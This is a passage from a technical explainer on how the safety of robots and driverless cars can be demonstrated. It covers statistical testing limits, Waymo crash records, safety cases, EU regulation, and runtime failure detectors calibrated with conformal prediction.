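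One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure probability from 3.0/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester who allows for one failure needs about 4,740 trials to support the same 99.9% reliability. The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts.

The bound also works for distance. If a car has dangerous failures at a constant rate λ per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is exp(−λm). After m miles without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on λ is therefore about 3/m.

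Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3.00 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about twelve and a half years.

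A very safe fleet could fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety, so test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale.

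### The case against testing alone

Aircraft have to meet stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flying hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. The requirement excludes software faults, for which the certification guidance they quote sets no numerical limit. Littlewood and Strigini object to exempting software when engineers quantify the other risks.

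In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

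Developers can try to save time by removing faults and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, reducing its failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. The curve predicted that the program would reach the one-in-a-billion target once 23 bugs had been removed. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve held that far.

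Running the software faster than real time helps only if the software receives few inputs in service. If a test takes 0.1 seconds per input, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing, while one that receives ten inputs per second needs over a million years. Robot controllers are usually more like the second system.

Butler and Finelli also considered running three separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If each version fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour and the failures are independent, two versions fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour because the programmers made similar mistakes, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing none, so it could not justify assuming independence.

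These arguments treat the software as a black box with a constant chance of failure per input. They also assume that test inputs follow the operational profile and that testers recognise every wrong output. Dropping these assumptions generally makes the problem harder. A robot's operational profile is uncertain and changes from site to site.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. They ask how long a program will run before its next failure if an observer knows only that it has run for a time t₀ without one. With a prior belief meant to represent complete ignorance, the probability that it survives a further time t is

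t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer starts out ignorant of a system's reliability, then after 1,000 hours without a failure the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Other ways of representing that ignorance change the numbers somewhat, but not by several orders of magnitude. To believe after a 1,000-hour test that the system's median life is a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test.

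A development method's good record cannot supply the missing evidence either. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the expected chance that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure is still about one in 22. Combining the record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the improvement dramatic.

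Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

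### How much reliability does a robot need?

Testing may still be useful for more modest targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He also warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody depends on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Testers can demonstrate that figure. For a robot's protective stop, they would need about 30,000 demands without a failure, which would take 83 hours on a rig that triggered the stop every ten seconds. The rig would still have to vary the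 speed, load and floor, because 30,000 identical stops show little about stops under other conditions.

Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* accepts that prior testing cannot establish a low enough failure rate for critical systems such as avionics, but questions whether the software has to be so reliable. The answer depends on how likely a software failure is to injure someone. If a padded arm moves so slowly that only 1 collision in 100 hurts anyone, its software can fail 100 times as often as it could if every collision hurt someone, with the same number of injuries.

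How reliable a robot needs to be also depends on how often people fail at the same task. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people are quite prone to failure in some tasks, such as surgery, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Failing less often than a surgeon is an easier standard to meet than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but a hospital still has to establish how often its surgeons fail.

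### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage and accidents. Strigini, Zhao and colleagues objected that developers also have evidence from design reviews, simulation and track tests. One of these researchers writes in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions that support some confidence in it before it drives on public roads.

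Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of that confidence. Many prior distributions fit such a statement, so the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any driving, that a car's death rate is at most one-tenth of the human rate. Call this confidence θ, the low rate ε and the human rate q. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than q. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, where a run without deaths is least likely among the good rates. It puts the other 10% just above q, where such a run is most likely among the bad rates. After m miles without a death, the confidence is

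θ exp(−εm) / [θ exp(−εm) + (1 − θ) exp(−qm)].

With ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ and q = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, confidence reaches 95% after 76 million miles, compared with 275 million for the zero-failure bound. But the reduction comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who started with 50% confidence would need 300 million miles, and one who started with 10% would need 524 million.

The method also shows why driving alone cannot support very strong claims. If the assessor wants confidence that the rate is at most ε, the worst case puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above ε. Driving cannot distinguish that rate from ε, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however far the car drives. The assessor therefore has to justify the 90% on grounds other than the developer's enthusiasm.

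### Making rare failures more common in simulation

Testers can also look for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Importance sampling makes these situations more common in a simulation, then corrects the result for having done so. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, describe the general procedure, which a hypothetical pavement delivery robot can illustrate:

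1. The tester writes down how likely each scenario is in use. Suppose the pavement is wet on 1% of trips, and someone runs across the robot's path on 1% of trips. If these events are independent, they coincide on one trip in 10,000.
2. The tester chooses a second distribution in which dangerous scenarios are common. Here, half the simulated trips have both a wet pavement and a runner.
3. The program draws scenarios from the second distribution, simulates the robot in each and records any collision.
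4. It gives each collision a weight equal to the scenario's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. For a wet pavement with a runner, this is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002.
5. It adds up the weights and divides by the total number of simulated trips.

Suppose the robot hits one runner in 100 on wet pavement and is otherwise safe. In 10,000 simulated trips, it meets about 5,000 runners on wet pavement and hits about 50. The estimated risk is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one collision per million trips. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million trips to produce as many collisions.

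The correction is accurate only if the probabilities in the first step are accurate. If people run more when it rains, and someone crosses the robot's path on 10% of wet trips, the dangerous combination may occur ten times as often as the tester assumed, making the estimate ten times too low. Simulating more trips makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. If the scenario model contains no glass doors, the estimate omits collisions with them. An inaccurate simulator can also bias the result by making the robot's brakes or sensors work better than they really do.

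Adaptive stress testing, which Kochenderfer and colleagues developed, searches for likely ways to fail instead of estimating a probability:

1. The tester defines a failure and a probability model for disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements.
2. At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, and the robot responds.
3. The program earns a large reward if the robot fails. It loses more reward for less probable disturbances, usually in proportion to the negative logarithm of their probability. If the run ends without a failure, it also loses reward according to how far the robot was from failing.
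4. The program uses the rewards to choose better disturbances in the next run, often by reinforcement learning or a tree search.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search favours the most probable sequence that causes a failure. For example, a sequence that causes a crash through a one-in-1,000 stumble and two one-in-100 sensor errors has a probability of one in ten million. A sequence that causes a crash through three one-in-20 disturbances has a probability of one in 8,000, so engineers would want to see it first.

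A wrong probability model can make a search for failures concentrate on freak accidents and miss ordinary ones. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because it may not have covered the situations where failures occur. Finding one probable crash doesn't give the total risk, since thousands of less probable sequences may together contribute more to it.

### Do accelerated tests give repeatable answers?

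Two laboratories that run the same importance-sampling test on the same robot may get different results. Capito and colleagues repeated a published test for driving software 100 times on one simulated car and got 100 different risk estimates. The number of tests per run also varied widely, with a maximum of nearly 90,000 for that car but only about 4,000 for other cars with worse driving software.

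The program in those tests stopped when its estimate of the error fell below a threshold, so a lucky series of draws could end a run early. Capito and colleagues propose calculating the number of tests in advance. They would then round the test result using a randomly chosen set of values that every laboratory shares, as in Weng and colleagues' test of the humanoid.

They tried this on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright after a push. For each of three controllers, 100 runs of 145,800 samples gave identical answers. They also tested two controllers for Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot. For each controller, 35 runs of 10,939 samples again gave identical answers. With the older stopping rule, every run gave a different answer, and 35 of the 1,225 possible pairings of one run per Rabbit controller ranked the riskier controller as safer.

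The new method's error bounds were 0.1 for the pendulum and 0.2 for Rabbit. These are small enough to compare robots that often fall over, but too large to show whether a failure occurs once in a thousand trials or once in a million. Repeatable results can also be wrong if the scenario model is wrong. No standard gives the distribution of pushes that a legged robot encounters, so the researchers had to assume one, and any error in it would affect every laboratory that used it.

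### What driverless cars' crash records show

Commercial service eventually provided the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
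|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo shows its intervals only in charts, so those in the table are calculated from its published totals, treating the human rates as exact. The totals imply that Waymo's vehicles had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58.

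The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries in this way, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo.

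The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 for the benchmark, a reduction of 96%. It had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Earlier studies also found reductions. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo also helped to produce. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims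 92% lower than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of recent models, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

### Is the comparison fair?

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent examination of the federal crash reports, cites an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. That analysis found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo reports a larger reduction for injuries, but that figure covers a different set of crashes.

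Jang compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, a method that does not require mileage and so can include every operator. Among crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share that involved turning across another vehicle's path was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. The share that involved a single vehicle was 19% to 56% of the human share. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be struck as to strike the other vehicle. Most of Waymo's many front-to-rear crashes were therefore probably other drivers hitting its cars.

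Abrupt braking could still contribute to those crashes. Jang found that driverless cars hit from behind were not stationary unusually often, but they could have been braking suddenly while still moving.

A more serious problem is that about half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, with nobody inside to injure. In the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless cases and 66% of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

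Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. The reply is persuasive because the airbag reduction is as large as the injury reduction. As a rough check, scaling up Waymo's injury rate by the ratio of Jang's 44% to 28% gives about 1.05 injury crashes per million miles, still 72% below the human benchmark.

The crash reports have weaknesses. Operators write the crash descriptions, and Jang used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way because its classifications tended to follow the operator's account. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. Tow-aways are also a misleading sign of damage, because operators tow cars that cannot resume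 driving by themselves, even when the damage is slight. Only the driverless car needed towing in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party did.

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing average local driving, but it does not show whether a Waymo car is safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo says that no public data allow that comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

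### Which severities the mileage can settle

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury and airbag crashes than the human benchmark on the streets where they drive. The overall reduction in serious injuries is also too large to be due to chance. But the record includes only three serious-injury crashes, so a few missing police reports would change the rate noticeably. Six more crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 84%.

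Results for single cities can be much weaker. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which appears as a 100% reduction in each. Human drivers would be expected to have about 10, 3.6 and 1.9 such crashes over the same distances. At those rates, the chance of seeing none is below one in 10,000 in Los Angeles and about 3% in Austin, but 15% in Atlanta, so the Atlanta result is compatible with the human serious-injury rate.

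Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths alone, and it doesn't report them separately. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. That distance is close to their 275 million miles, but their bound applies only if there are no deaths. After one death, a fleet would need 435 million miles. Their rate also comes from all American roads, including freeways and country roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out.

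The intervals also treat crashes as independent events. But all the cars share software, so one cyberattack or faulty update could cause many crashes in a day. Years of data on isolated crashes give little information about how likely that is.

### What evidence survives an update?

Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Many of the miles come from recent releases. The company had reported 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so more than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026. But the total also includes miles from older releases, which passengers no longer ride with.

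Waymo said in June 2026 that its cars drive more than four million miles a week. The table shows how many miles a single release would have to drive without the event in question to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim about one release | Miles needed | Weeks at 4 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | 14 million | 4 |
| Less than double the serious-injury rate of earlier releases | 136 million | 34 |
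| A lower death rate than 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 69 |

A company with a large fleet can check within weeks that a release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do. It takes much longer to detect that a release is twice as dangerous as the previous one. A company with 50 robots may never be able to do either before its next update.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much harm a bad fix may do. Developers therefore cannot simply combine the records from before and after a change. They need evidence that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour, and the strength of that evidence depends on the design. Tests of a separate speed limiter still apply after an update to the policy alone, as does the braking proof. If developers retrain one network that controls everything, its old record supports much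 weaker conclusions.

Measurements that do not depend on the software, such as brake wear, floor friction or how often children run into the road, remain useful for a new release if the hardware and the site are unchanged. Developers can also replay recorded scenes in simulation to see whether the new release repeats old mistakes. This catches many regressions, but people may react differently to the new release than they did to the old one in the recordings.

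### Safety cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, developers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to produce a safety case, submit it to independent assessment and monitor whether its claims hold in use. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a particular technology.

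Part of the case for a hospital delivery robot might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches any stationary person it detects | A proof of stopping distance, and brake tests on wet and dry floors | A floor more slippery than those in the tests |
| It detects at least 99.9% of people in its path | 2,995 varied trials without a miss | People or clothing unlike those in the trials |
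| It stays in the corridors that the tests covered | Tests of its map limits, and logs from use | A mistake in an updated map |

Neither the proof nor the trials would be enough alone. The last column lists what the hospital should monitor after the robot starts work. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators. If missed detections rise, for example, developers should re-examine the argument before anyone is hurt.

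A safety case can contain a mistake that nobody notices. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses of very improbable accidents are often wrong, even when the analysts act in good faith. Suppose an analysis supports a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the claimed rate. Refining the calculated rate to 10⁻¹⁰ would barely change the expected rate, but an independent check that halved the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it.

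### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers most robots other than road vehicles. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, including those from behaviour it develops after sale. The machine's control system must withstand foreseeable stresses and outside influences, and faults in its hardware or logic must not create a hazard. A machine that learns or acts autonomously must also stay within its defined task and range of movement.

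Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, if it keeps learning, control the risk that it will train on its own biased outputs.

The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. How directly Article 15 applies to a robot depends on which product law covers it. Road vehicles, for example, have their own approval rules.

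Neither law sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures or a minimum number of tests. A manufacturer has to decide what level is appropriate and be ready to defend that choice to an assessor or a court.

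## Can a robot tell when it is about to fail?

Some failures will remain whatever level of safety a manufacturer chooses. A robot that recognises one in time can prevent harm by stopping or asking for help. Programs called failure detectors, or runtime monitors, check a robot as it works and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail. Agia argues that robots need these programs because even a policy trained on a lot of data will eventually encounter situations that make it fail.

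### Two kinds of uncertainty

A robot's prediction of an outcome can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data the robot has learned from, as when a crumpled bag slips from the suction cup half the time for no reason visible in the camera image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the robot has learned, as when it meets a kind of packaging it has never handled. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is the only one of the two that indicates an unfamiliar situation.

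One way to separate them is to train several copies of a model and compare their forecasts. If copy i gives a pick a probability pᵢ of success, and the average forecast is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part, and the second estimates the epistemic part by measuring how much the copies disagree. If every copy forecasts 50%, the total of 0.25 is all aleatoric. If half the copies forecast 10% and half 90%, the average is still 50%, but 0.16 of the 0.25 is epistemic.

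The division between randomness and what the robot could learn depends on its sensors. If a better camera showed the crease that makes the bag slip, the robot could learn to predict some of the slips that now look random. The copies may also share a gap in their training data and agree on a wrong answer.

### Why a policy can be confident and wrong

Training rewards a model for correct answers on its training data but does little to constrain its confidence on other inputs. Suppose a program learns to tell bags from cartons by a shininess score s. Cartons score about 2 and bags about 8, and the program's confidence that an item is a bag is 1/(1 + exp(5 − s)). For an ordinary bag, this confidence is 95%. For a foil balloon with a score of 15, it is 99.995%, although the program has never seen a balloon, because the confidence keeps rising as s increases.

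Large robot policies have a similar problem. Some of them produce each movement as a series of tokens, as a language model produces text, and assign a probability to every token. *SAFE* (2025) tested four ways of using these probabilities to predict failure. On average, they scored 48% to 56% at distinguishing successes from failures on familiar tasks and 54% to 62% on new ones, where guessing would score 50% on either.

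Other policies produce movements without an estimate of confidence. The policy that closed its gripper where the missing bottle usually stood, for example, moved almost as it usually did, so the regularity of its movement would not have warned a supervisor.

### What failure detectors measure

The simplest detectors measure how far the robot's current observations are from those in its training data or in earlier successful runs. They usually compare the network's internal summaries of the images, because two pictures of the same scene can differ in thousands of pixels. In random network distillation, for example, one network produces arbitrary outputs and a second learns to copy them on familiar data. The second network copies badly on unfamiliar data, so its error measures novelty.

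Other detectors measure disagreement, either between separately trained models or between several actions drawn from one policy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses just two models, the policy controlling the robot and an independently trained one. Disagreement between actions from a single policy is harder to interpret, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side will produce very different actions even when both would work.

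A third approach compares a robot's plans over time. Many policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Agia's detector, STAC, samples many possible plans at each step and measures how much the distribution of actions in the overlap has changed since the previous step. It adds up these changes over the trial. A policy that keeps switching between left and right accumulates a high score, but the score stays low if the sampled plans include both directions and their distribution changes little from step to step.

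STAC cannot detect a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as carrying a box to the wrong table, but a second model can check for this. Sentinel, which Agia and his co-authors published in 2024, gives a vision-language model a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the trial so far. The model assesses whether the robot is making progress, and Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or this model detects a failure.

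Agia compared the approaches on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, including boxes of unfamiliar sizes.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar observations, using the policy's own image encoder | 94% | 70% |
| Spread of the policy's sampled actions | 26% | 96% |
| Change in plans over time (STAC) | 99% | 94% |
| Vision-language model watching video | 77% | 91% |
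| Sentinel (STAC and the vision-language model) | 100% | 87% |

The distance detector did badly because unfamiliar situations do not always lead to failure. The policy succeeded in 41% of trials with unfamiliar boxes, and the detector raised a false alarm in each of those successful trials. When given a single image instead of the video, the vision-language model classified every trial as a failure.

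On this task, adding the vision-language model to STAC mostly added false alarms. The model helped much more in tests where the robots tended to stall or drift off course. STAC alone caught 44% of those failures, and Sentinel caught 93%. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 69% to 100%.

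### Later comparisons

Detectors that did very well in one study have done less well in others. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared nine scores, including STAC but not Sentinel's vision-language model. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successes, because a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly not flagged. Guessing at random would score 50%.

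The best score in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. The best-scoring method differed from test to test, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. The most consistent method was logpZO, a new measure of how unusual an observation is. STAC was sometimes the most accurate, but it took 1.45 seconds to compute each step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO.

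*SAFE* learns from failures as well as successes. Its developers noticed that a policy's internal activity looks similar when different tasks go wrong, so they trained a small network to recognise that pattern. On simulated tasks it had not seen, the network's average discrimination was 78%, compared with 74% for the best older method. On two of the four combinations of policy and benchmark, some older methods did slightly better than either version of *SAFE*. The network runs in less than a millisecond, so it can check a policy at every step.

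A more recent paper, *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), compared failure detectors on nine LIBERO tasks on which the policy succeeded in 30% to 70% of trials. Its own detector, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, was 79% accurate, the best result in that test. On a second set of simulated tasks, the detector only matched the best older method.

Vision-language models are also still unreliable at judging whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, asking whether each attempt had succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%. The models did well when success depended on an object visibly moving, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that required close contact, such as pushing a peg fully into a hole. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success. The five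 models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors produce a score with no natural scale, so someone has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from examples:

1. The tester runs the robot under the conditions of use and keeps N successful trials that played no part in training the detector.
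2. For each trial, the program records the highest score the detector gave at any moment.
3. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The program sorts the N recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In use, the detector raises an alarm as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold using 19 successful trials and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. When the trials' scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score in position 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the highest. If the next successful trial is of the same kind as these, each of the 20 trials is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new trial exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most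 1 in 20.

This reasoning holds however the scores are distributed and however poor the detector is, but the number of trials limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With ten trials, the number Agia used for the chair task, the lowest is 1 in 11, or about 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the small correction for the number of trials, so it calls its false-alarm rate approximate.

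A fixed threshold can be too crude if scores normally rise at certain moments, such as when the gripper closes. FAIL-Detect and *SAFE* therefore vary the threshold during a trial. At each moment, it equals the average score of the calibration trials plus a margin, chosen so that a new successful trial stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α.

The 5% false-alarm rate is guaranteed only as an average over all the sets of 19 trials that the tester might have collected. About one set in seven would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10% (0.9¹⁹ is 13.5%). The guarantee also covers only successful trials, so a detector that gave random scores would meet it but catch only about 5% of failures. Agia notes that a guarantee about catching failures would also require examples of failed trials.

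*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates one range of scores on successful trials and another on known failures, and treats a trial outside both ranges as unfamiliar.

### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction can also tell a robot when to ask a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, describes KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, KnowNo works as follows:

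1. The language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 scenarios with known correct answers. The score for each scenario is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. For a target of 85%, the simplest version of the method uses the 341st lowest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gave 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, the robot would keep both and have to ask.

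The options the robot keeps then include the correct one in at least 85% of new scenarios, on average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter, so that 99% of calibration sets of that size would meet the target. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. A separate 95% guarantee for each of five steps could leave only a 77% chance that all five are right.

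In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo with a target success rate of 85% chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose correctly in 62%. With a simpler method, the robot also reached 87% but asked for help in 81% of trials. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters, the robot using KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

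A guaranteed success rate may therefore require a lot of help. A robot that sorted toy food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75%, asked at least one question in 92% of trials. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The kitchen robot completed the task in just 76% of trials, because it sometimes chose the correct plan and then failed to carry it out. The guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot has correctly identified the objects in front of it.

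### When conditions shift

Conformal prediction requires the calibration trials and the new trial to be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. A new supplier, a worn gripper or a drifting sensor can break this condition.

A different mix of ordinary situations can also change a detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose the picking robot's detector raises an alarm in 1% of successful carton picks and half of successful bag picks. In a normal shift, with 360 successful carton picks and 32 successful bag picks, its false-alarm rate is 5%. If half of the 400 items are bags, but the robot, the detector and the type of bag stay the same, the robot still drops one bag in five. There are then 200 successful carton picks and 160 successful bag picks, and the false-alarm rate rises to 23%.

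Xu and colleagues saw this problem in a more severe form on real robots. When a trial started with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, or with a towel of a different colour, some detectors calibrated under ordinary conditions flagged nearly every success as a failure. Calibrating separately for each setting helped, but it requires successful trials in every new one. The successes in these settings were often slow or jerky, so some alarms may have pointed to real problems.

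If only the mix of conditions has changed, a program can give more weight to the calibration trials that resemble current use, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows how to estimate how much a shift has weakened the guarantee, using new data for which nobody has recorded the right answers. Neither method helps much if the calibration data contain nothing like the new conditions.

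Another approach adjusts the threshold continually as errors appear. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of COVID-19 data, found that this restored the target coverage even after a severe shift, but made the predictions much less informative. With this approach, a robot like KnowNo's would keep more options and ask more questions, and it would also have to find out which of its decisions had been wrong.

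Developers can prepare for likely shifts by including them in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues added trials with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate *SAFE*. The new version separated successes from failures better for two policies in simulation and two on a real robot arm.

SAFECAST's alarms were still poor for one of the two policies on the real arm. Rajaprakash and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and averaged it over nine threshold settings. *SAFE* scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but an alarm in every trial would have scored 0.73. For the other policy on the same arm, SAFECAST scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for an alarm in every trial.

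### False alarms

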